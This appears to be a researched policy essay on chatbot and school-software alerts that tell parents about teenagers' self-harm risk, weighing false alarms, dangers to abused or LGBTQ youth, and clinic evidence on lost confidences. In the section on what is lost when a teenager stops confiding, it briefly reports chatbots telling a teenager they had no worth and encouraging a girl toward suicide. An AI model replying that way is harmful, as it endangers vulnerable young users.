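American schools have used similar alerts for years, and much has depended on the adults who receive them. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle, one of the best-known products, covers about six million students in roughly 1,500 school districts. Its software scans what students write on school devices and accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. Gaggle's employees check what it finds and alert the school, which may then call the parents.

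Human review has not eliminated false alarms. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts over ten months. Over 200 were about homework. One set of alerts wrongly flagged nudity and sent students in a photography class to the principal's office. Officials took a little over a third of the alerts seriously, which is close to the 29% in the example, but Gaggle looks for many problems besides suicide. Officials also said that the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Lawrence later replaced Gaggle with a similar product, according to Smith, in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*.

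In Vancouver, Washington, alerts flagged about 10% of students within a year, and about one in four at one arts school. A student there had to see the principal because of a mildly violent scene in a short story. But a counsellor in the district said that families often hadn't known about a problem until the school called, which fits the 32% in the MMGuardian survey. In a district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used the software to ask for help, typing messages knowing that staff would read them.

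The worst outcomes came from how adults responded to alerts. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in a chat with friends. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric assessment, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these hospitalisations may have saved a life, but a lawyer quoted by Lurye said many children remember such an assessment as traumatic and damaging.

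Chatbot alerts to parents avoid some of these problems because they normally go to one family rather than to a school or the police. But parents have less support than a school with a counsellor, and less practice in telling a joke from a threat.

The best evidence that alerts prevent suicide comes from *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compared 65 American counties where schools had used Beacon, another monitoring product, for a sustained period with 1,236 control counties. Suicide rates were similar in both groups before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the counties with Beacon, and the difference remained after adjusting for region and population.

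A difference that large would make alerts one of the most effective ways to prevent suicide, which is a reason for caution. Beacon mainly covers school devices and accounts, so it misses much of what teenagers write. Counties that kept paying for it may also have hired more counsellors or run other prevention programmes. The result justifies a trial that randomly assigns the software to schools, but it doesn't show what would happen if the alerts went to parents.

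Other evidence is thin. Bryan and Lurye report that in 2023 RAND, a research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The same report described the tools as potentially useful, according to K-12 Dive. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, but the digital rights group EFF objects that the company designed the measure. Accuracy probably varies between products. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 school monitoring companies and found that only six reported having people review what the software flagged.

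### What parents want to know and what experts would tell them

Parents want to be alerted to more chatbot conversations than child development experts would report to them. For the main study in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed eight parents and 13 experts excerpts from real conversations between young people and fictional characters on Character.AI.

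Parents often considered a whole conversation high-risk because of a single mention of suicide or one flirtatious exchange. Experts looked for patterns, such as a teenager who kept bringing up self-harm or depended more and more on the chatbot. The table compares parents' and experts' views with the alerts that OpenAI and Meta send.

| What comes up | Many parents | Most experts | OpenAI and Meta |
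|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm | Alert at once | Alert, though some would wait for a pattern | Alert after human review |
| Ordinary sadness or loneliness | Some want to know | No alert | No alert |
| Sex, drugs or bullying | Alert | Offer help, or encourage the teenager to tell an adult | No alert, though Meta's topic list may show the general subject |

The experts disagreed about how a chatbot should respond when a teenager mentions suicide. One wanted it to follow the same rule as a counsellor and report any mention. Another wanted it to answer a passing remark with a hotline number and tell the parents only if the remarks continued. Waiting for a pattern reduces false alarms, but it misses a teenager who mentions suicide only once before attempting it.

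Experts also worried that constant oversight would damage trust, and that some parents would overreact or not know what to do. But limiting alerts for these reasons can also deprive teenagers of a parent's help. A parent could raise bullying with the school, for example, while a chatbot can only suggest that the teenager tell someone.

*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) also found that parents want broad alerts but not constant access. The researchers showed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 a dozen simulated exchanges with a chatbot. Most preferred getting a message about worrying activity to watching every conversation. Twenty were concerned about what a child's question might reveal, such as a request for a really mean joke about a classmate, and often cared less about the chatbot's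 reply.

Whether an alert is a false alarm depends on what the parent wants to know about. An alert that a 16-year-old asked about cannabis is useful to a mother who asked to hear about drugs, but a false alarm to one who wants to hear only about emergencies. Some parents suggested that companies let families choose which categories trigger alerts. But a parent who chooses every category will get many more alerts, and may stop reading them before an important one arrives.

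Both studies are small, and neither asked teenagers what they would accept. Yu and colleagues recruited their experts through an online research panel and required only a relevant degree or work experience, so not all of the experts treat suicidal teenagers.

Parents and experts agreed more about what an alert should contain. They wanted context and advice on starting the conversation, not just a warning or a transcript. Some participants suggested adding a risk level or showing how often the subject had come up. OpenAI's brief alerts give little of this context. More detail would help a parent who is trying to respond well, but it would also tell a hostile parent more about the teenager.

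### When home is the danger

Alerts are based on the assumption that the parent will help. Suppose a girl tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because her father hits her. If his account is the one linked to hers, the alert about self-harm goes to him, not her mother. He would not see what she wrote, but he would know it was serious and could demand to see her phone.

The American Academy of Pediatrics warns that gay and transgender students whose online activity sets off an alert may have to reveal their identity to caregivers or school staff. Bryan and Lurye describe a case in Durham, North Carolina, in which an advocate told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023. In Vancouver, alerts may have outed at least six students to school staff.

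These teenagers may be common among those whose parents receive alerts. In the MMGuardian survey, parents described 13% of the children as transgender or gender diverse, and only 53% as heterosexual. But a survey of parents can't identify teenagers whose parents don't know their sexual orientation or gender identity, and those teenagers have the most to lose from an alert.

OpenAI and Meta leave the teenager's messages out of their alerts, which is a partial safeguard. An alert that mentions only self-harm doesn't reveal that a boy is gay, but the Durham case suggests that it can still lead a parent to ask questions he isn't ready to answer.

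A better safeguard is to ask what the danger is before deciding whom to tell. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a wellbeing chatbot for students that does this:

1. Software detects a possible sign of self-harm, violence, abuse or harassment, and the chatbot asks the student whether there is a risk of serious harm.
2. A student who says yes chooses from a list that includes being worried about someone hurting them.
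3. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm.
4. If the student confirms a serious problem, the chatbot suggests a crisis hotline and helps with a safety plan, while the system alerts school staff.

School staff can act when a parent is the threat, though they can expose a student too. When a teenager uses ChatGPT at home, no school staff are involved. ChatGPT's reviewers could withhold an alert when a conversation suggests abuse and give the teenager a child protection hotline instead, which is close to what the experts preferred when parents would not help. But reviewers would have to decide quickly from a few messages, and a mistake could either warn an abuser or leave a suicidal teenager without help from the adult most likely to be nearby.

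Deciding whether to alert a parent would be easier if the teenager could name a second contact when the accounts are linked. An aunt, a grandparent or a school counsellor could then receive alerts that should not go to the parent. The contact would have to be in place before a crisis, and a controlling parent might object or insist on choosing the person. This option also would not help teenagers who have no adult they trust.

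Teenagers also need to know in advance who will receive an alert and what it will contain. A notice buried in the terms of service is unlikely to be enough. Several of the seven adults interviewed after triggering an alert on Sona were surprised when a clinician contacted them, including some who remembered the app's warning that this might happen. One suggested stating this plainly on a separate page at sign-up. With clear notice, a teenager who is afraid of her father could call a hotline instead of typing something that might reach him.

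## Will teenagers confide less in a chatbot that may tell their parents?

Some teenagers probably will confide less, but nobody seems to have measured how many. The closest evidence comes from health care. In a Californian experiment, teenagers were somewhat more willing to discuss sensitive subjects with a doctor who promised confidentiality. In American clinics, many girls said they would stay away if the clinic had to tell their parents, especially girls whose parents did not already know they went. If teenagers respond to chatbot alerts in the same way, the alerts will most discourage those who have not told their parents about a problem, whose parents would learn the most from an alert.

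### What teenagers confide, and what parents notice

Most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). Of these, 19% had asked a chatbot for such advice, and 63% of those who had asked had told nobody. The share who had asked was 13% in 2024, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026). It is probably below 19% among 13- to 17-year-olds, since participants aged 18 to 21 were much more likely to ask than the youngest.

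Cantor said in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that many seem to talk to chatbots about their problems without parents, clinicians or other adults knowing. But the 63% who kept quiet about using the chatbot may still have told someone about the problem. A girl may have told her mother that she is anxious without mentioning that she also tells ChatGPT.

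*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compares what teenagers and parents write about AI companions on Reddit. The researchers counted any chatbot, including ChatGPT, as a companion if people used it for company, emotional support or roleplay. They collected 1,628 relevant posts written between January 2023 and July 2026 from two forums for teenagers and six for parents. An AI model labelled the topics of each post, and the researchers checked its labels against their own on a sample of 100 posts.

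| Subject of the post | Teenagers' forums (1,489 posts) | Parents' forums (139 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or personal advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romantic or sexual chat | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice. Some uses leave signs outside the chat, such as a light on at 2 a.m., and others, such as explicit messages, stand out when a parent reads it. Venting about a fight with a friend does neither, because it looks like any other conversation. This would explain why parents mention dependence nearly as often as teenagers do, mention sexual content far more often, and rarely mention comfort.

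The responses parents described fit the same explanation. In 39% of their posts, they described restricting access, often by deleting an app they had just discovered, and in 37%, supervising, mostly by reading chat logs. Only four posts described a parent joining in, but 32% described talking to the child about rules or risks. With so few posts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so talking may be as common as restricting or supervising.

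The study is better evidence of what parents post than of what they know. Parents usually write to these forums after a discovery or a crisis. A father who knows that his son complains to ChatGPT about a teacher, and sees no harm in it, has little reason to ask for advice there. The parents' posts also covered children of any age, including preschoolers. A teenager's post counted if it merely named a companion app, so the 31% is a share of posts, not of teenagers. Teenagers who use Reddit are also not typical of teenagers in general.

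Chatbot controls expose some of the use that teenagers could previously assume was private. A parent skimming a log for explicit messages would probably pass over a conversation about a quarrel, but Meta's topic list can bring it to the parent's attention under the heading "Relationships".

### The missing experiment

No experiment or published usage data appears to compare what teenagers tell a chatbot when their parents may find out with what they tell it when their parents won't. Driscoll and colleagues, who interviewed parents about monitoring chatbots, suggest children's willingness to disclose as a subject for future research. A few of the parents had noticed the issue themselves. One thought that whether a child feels comfortable asking a chatbot awkward questions might depend on expecting that it "will not reveal" them.

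Chatbot companies could test whether parental alerts make teenagers confide less. Meta's self-harm alerts started in four countries before the rest of the world, so the company could check whether supervised teenagers there mentioned distress less often after the alerts began. It could then compare that change with the change among supervised teenagers elsewhere over the same months. It would also need to ask some of the teenagers whom else they had told about their distress.

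### A doctor's promise

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) describes the experiment most similar to confiding in a chatbot that rarely alerts parents. In this randomised trial, 562 pupils at three suburban high schools in California each listened to one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one, promised it with exceptions in another, and did not mention it in the third. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with this doctor.

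Of the pupils given either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or alcohol, or mental health, compared with 39% when the doctor made no promise. The difference was statistically significant in the researchers' test, but its margin of error is about nine points, so the true gain could be very small. The promise more clearly affected whether pupils would see the doctor again.

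| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Pupils who would come back |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% |
| Completely confidential | 72% |

A chatbot that alerts parents only to serious danger resembles the doctor who promised confidentiality with exceptions. Those exceptions put off about one in seven of the pupils who would otherwise have returned. Pupils still seemed more willing to return after the limited promise than when the doctor said nothing about confidentiality, although that nine-point gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, teenagers may confide more in a chatbot if the company explains exactly when it will tell a parent than if it leaves them to guess.

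The trial measured intentions, since the pupils were imagining a visit to a doctor they had only heard on tape. It also tested the effect of a promise they had just heard. A teenager who accepted a parent's invitation to link accounts in March may have forgotten about the alerts by October, and they would then do little to deter her from confiding. An alert to her own parents or a friend's could quickly change that.

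### When the clinic has to tell

Proposals to make American clinics notify parents about contraception led researchers to ask girls how they would respond. *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (2002) reports a survey of 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Wisconsin clinics run by Planned Parenthood, a sexual health care provider. Of these girls, 59% said that if the clinic had to tell their parents they were seeking prescribed contraceptives, they would stop using at least some of its services or delay tests or treatment for sexually transmitted infections.

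The result most relevant to chatbots is that 11% of the girls said they would stop or delay testing or treatment for infections, even though the survey stated clearly that clinics would notify parents only about contraceptives. Similarly, a teenager who hears that ChatGPT can contact her parents may stop asking it about drugs or a pregnancy scare, although its alerts don't cover those topics.

Rachel Jones and colleagues at the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that campaigns for reproductive rights, surveyed more than 1,500 girls at family planning clinics in 33 states in 2003 and 2004. They found that 59% said they would still come to a clinic for birth control if it had to notify their parents.

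That average combines two very different groups. For 60% of the girls, a parent already knew about the clinic, usually because the girl had told them or the parent had suggested going. Most of these girls would keep attending. Among those who had not discussed the visit with their parents, 70% said they would stop coming, and a quarter said they would have unsafe sex. According to the Guttmacher Institute's summary, whether parents already knew was the strongest predictor of whether a girl would keep attending. Only 7% of girls said they would stop having sex, the behaviour that worried their parents.

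If chatbots work the same way, alerts will have little effect on how much teenagers confide in a chatbot if they already talk to their parents, and those parents will learn little from the alerts. Most of the teenagers who confide less will be those who have told their parents nothing.

#### What teenagers did

Changes in the law provide evidence of teenagers' behaviour as well as their intentions. Until 1992, minors in Connecticut needed a parent's consent for an HIV test. *The impact of parental consent on the HIV testing of minors* (Meehan, Hansen and Klein, 1997) compared records from publicly funded test sites for the year before the state dropped this requirement and the year after. Tests of 13- to 17-year-olds rose from 392 to 801, and visits rose by 44%, according to *Parental Consent and Rate of HIV Testing in Adolescents* (Kirchner, 1998).

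Meehan and colleagues had no other state for comparison, so growing publicity about HIV might explain some of the rise. But publicity alone would probably have brought in more worried teenagers at low risk as well, and the number of low-risk teenagers stayed the same while the number at high risk tripled. The old rule seems to have kept away the teenagers who most needed the test.

Zavodny (2004), in *Fertility and parental consent for minors to receive contraceptives*, compared a suburban Illinois county that began requiring parental consent for contraceptives in 1998 with nearby counties. After the change, the proportion of births that were to women under 19 rose in that county relative to the others. This is a single county over a few years, but the result is consistent with the girls' stated intentions.

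### How far the clinic evidence carries over

These consent and notification rules were harsher than any chatbot alert. A parent who must consent can refuse, and a notification law applies to every girl who wants the pill, whereas OpenAI and Meta send alerts about a small minority of conversations. A girl may also expect punishment if her parents learn that she is having sex, but sympathy if they learn that she is desperate. The clinic figures therefore probably overstate how many teenagers would confide less in a chatbot because of rare alerts.

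Teenagers could also stop confiding in a chatbot more easily than they could stop going to a clinic. A 15-year-old in Wisconsin might have had no other clinic nearby, but a teenager whose ChatGPT account is linked to a parent's can open another chatbot in seconds.

Teenagers' comments about health AI suggest that their willingness to confide depends on both the subject and who receives the information. In *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 teenagers aged 13 to 17 about imagined products, including an AI tool that listens to a doctor's appointment and takes notes. Fear that parents would see sensitive information could keep a teenager from being fully honest during the appointment. The participants cared little who saw their exercise or sleep data, but they were uneasy about an AI recording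 what they told a doctor about mental health, sex or drugs.

But most of them liked the idea of a health app that would contact their *doctor* if it predicted a problem. One thought it could save many lives. They objected when the researchers suggested the app might also read emotions from their faces. These answers can't show how common such views are, because only sixteen people took part and the products were hypothetical, but they suggest that teenagers don't reject every alert on principle.

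Some teenagers are put off by anything that might give their parents even a hint about their private lives. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* asked teenage boys who have sex with males whether they would join a trial of medicine that prevents HIV. More than half worried that taking a daily pill would prompt their parents to question them about sex. Those with stronger concerns about confidentiality tended to be less willing to take part (a correlation of −0.45). A chatbot alert could raise the same fear even if it didn't show parents the messages.

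Fear of exposure can drive users away even when no parent is involved. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examined teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots. One user in the study described leaving a platform that had switched them to a restricted mode and asked for a face check, because they were afraid of being hacked or identified.

School monitoring is a closer match in one respect, since students know that software may pass what they type to an adult. This can even encourage students to confide, as it did with the student near Seattle who used the software to ask for help. But the software can't flag what students are too afraid to type, so a school's count of alerts can't show how many censored themselves.

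### When alerts are worth the silence

Alerts can do more good than harm even if they make some teenagers confide less. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 100 teenagers would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if it never contacted parents, and the company then introduces alerts:

- 20 of them stop confiding in it, which leaves 80;
- the system catches half of the 80, so 40 parents get an alert.

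The alerts do more good than harm if the total benefit to 40 teenagers exceeds the total loss to 20. The average alert must therefore do more than half as much good as the average lost disclosure does harm.

If a share *d* of teenagers stop confiding and the system catches a share *s* of the rest, alerts do more good than harm when (1 − *d*) × *s* × benefit is greater than *d* × loss. The benefit must therefore be more than *d* / ((1 − *d*) × *s*) times the loss.

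| Share who stop confiding | Alerts catch 10% | Alerts catch 50% | Alerts catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 6.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 70% | 23 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

The second row is close to the result of the Californian trial, in which pupils who heard no promise were about 16% less likely to disclose than those who heard one. The last row uses the share of girls who would have left the clinics because their parents didn't know. That figure is probably too pessimistic for rare alerts, but it shows how much harder the test is to meet when teenagers have a secret to keep.

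Whether alerts do more good than harm depends as much on how many crises the system catches as on how much less teenagers confide. If they confide 20% less, a system that catches one crisis in ten needs alerts five times as valuable to make up for it as a system that catches half. If no alerts arrive, as happened in the tests of newly linked ChatGPT accounts, nothing offsets the harm of teenagers confiding less. Teenagers react to what they believe the system will do, so a company can lose as much trust over alerts that don't work as over alerts that do.

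The basic example also assumes that every alert gives a parent new information. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 teenagers have already told a parent, and that the 20 who stop confiding in the chatbot all come from the other 60. Of the 40 in that group who still confide, the system detects 20 and alerts their parents. The other 20 alerts go to parents who already know. If only new information helps, there are 20 useful alerts and 20 lost disclosures, so the benefit of a useful alert must exceed the whole loss from a missed disclosure, rather than half of it. In practice the threshold would lie between the two, because a parent who already knows can still learn from an alert that the danger has become urgent.

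False alarms and angry reactions from parents raise the threshold further and reduce the average benefit of alerts. Even so, saving a few lives could outweigh a great many awkward family conversations.

### What is lost when a teenager stops confiding?

A teenager may be better off not confiding in a chatbot if it would have replied badly. Berkane and colleagues describe a teenager who used an AI as a therapist and was told they had no worth, and a parent who found encouragement toward suicide in a daughter's chat history. Other posts describe chatbots helping. One teenager reported that a chatbot told them their life was worth living. Another realised while talking to one that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault.

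Users' ratings don't show which kind of reply is more common. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 92% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it at least somewhat helpful, but nobody checked the advice. A friendly tone can also increase trust even when the advice is no better. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 two conversations in which a chatbot gave similar guidance to a pupil whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. One chatbot wrote like a devoted friend, and the other pointed out that AI has no feelings. The adolescents rated the friendly one as more trustworthy and felt closer to it.

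A teenager who stops confiding in ChatGPT probably loses some useful support. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT usually encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, even when it failed to refer them to crisis support. A teenager who stops confiding in a companion app with no safeguards may come to less harm. But parental alerts exist mainly on products with better safeguards, so a teenager who leaves because of the alerts may get worse replies elsewhere.

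#### Instead of a person, or on the way to one?

Confiding less in a chatbot does no harm if the teenager confides in a person instead. Some teenagers seem to use chatbots instead of people. About 9% of the posts on both the teenagers' and the parents' forums described AI replacing human contact. "I don't tell my parents or my friends anything, only ChatGPT", one teenager wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase. Alerts to parents might push a teenager like this back towards a friend or a parent.

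Other teenagers have nobody else to confide in. One with no family to turn to wrote that there was "nobody but me, my thoughts, and ChatGPT". Kim and colleagues found that adolescents who preferred a friendly chatbot had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred a plainer one or liked both. The adolescents only read conversations about a school project, and the study can't show cause and effect. But if the teenagers most drawn to confiding in a chatbot are also the least close to their parents, alerts will often go to parents they would not have chosen to tell.

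McBain and colleagues found that young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to ask a chatbot about it too (odds ratio 1.89). For example, if 17% of those who hadn't talked to a doctor asked a chatbot, about 28% of otherwise similar people who had talked to one would. This counts against the idea that chatbots simply replace doctors, but it doesn't show that chatbots lead anyone to a doctor, since a person in greater distress is likely to try both. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to follow teenagers from their first conversation with a chatbot and record whom they told next.

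### Four ways to design it

A company can show parents nothing from the conversations, send them rare alerts, give them a regular list of topics, or share the full text. No study has compared these designs, so the table's estimates of how much less teenagers would confide are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Design | What the teenager can expect | Likely loss of disclosure | What the parent gains |
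|---|---|---|---|
| No visibility | Parents learn nothing from the company | Smallest | Nothing |
| Rare alerts without messages | Parents hear if the company sees serious danger | Small for most; larger for those who fear their parents' reaction | A chance to act in a crisis, if the alert arrives |
| Weekly topic summaries | Parents see the subjects of ordinary conversations | Moderate, mainly on sex, drugs and relationships | Something to talk about, but little sign of danger |
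| Full transcripts | Parents may read everything | Largest | Full context for whatever the teenager still writes |

If parents can't see the chats, a teenager in danger depends on the chatbot's replies. Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues suggested ways to strengthen those replies without involving parents. One was a neutral character, separate from the others on a companion app, that would check in with the teenager after an intense conversation. Another was a direct line from the chat to a human professional. Either might help a teenager who would never accept an alert to their parents, but only if the teenager used it.

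Present evidence best supports rare alerts, at least for older teenagers. They match the limited promise that most of the Californian pupils could accept. Parents want alerts too. In the interviews by Driscoll and colleagues, 20 of 24 parents wanted them, 13 wanted transcripts they could read afterwards and 8 wanted summaries. Parents of older children were less interested in transcripts. But the case for rare alerts depends on a decent catch rate and on teenagers understanding that a question about contraception won't trigger one.

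Topic summaries are closer to the clinics' notification rule than to the doctor's limited promise, because an ordinary question is enough to put a subject on the list. A 16-year-old who asks Meta AI about the pill has to expect her parents to see a health category. The category is broad, which gives her some privacy, since she could have been asking about a cold. But it also shows her parents sub-topics she never raised, so she may avoid health questions altogether. The summaries also give parents poor warning of serious problems, because the same heading covers a mild worry and a crisis.

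Transcripts would let a parent tell a joke from a threat, which neither an alert nor a topic list can do. None of the main chatbots offers them, but parents who read the chats on a teenager's phone get much the same thing. One expert in the study by Yu and colleagues said no young person would willingly use a platform that logged everything for parents: "They wouldn't feel safe, because they'd feel like they're just being monitored." *Adolescent perspectives about their participation in alcohol intervention research in emergency care*, based on interviews with 27 teenagers in England, similarly found that having a parent in the room could stop them answering truthfully about drinking.

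Teenagers can also delete chats to hide them from their parents. One parent on Reddit knew that her daughter was doing this. If Berkane and colleagues are right about what stands out, a parent who reads the remaining logs will notice the sexual messages but may miss a less obvious conversation about feeling worthless.

The four designs can also be used in sequence. Driscoll and colleagues propose that a teenager's conversations stay private by default. A worrying conversation would lead to an alert and a short talk between parent and child. If that wasn't enough, the parent could see more, with the teenager's knowledge, until the worry had passed. The teenager would know in advance what could reduce her privacy and how she could regain it. Nobody has tested whether families would keep to such an arrangement, or whether a frightened parent would agree that the worry had passed.
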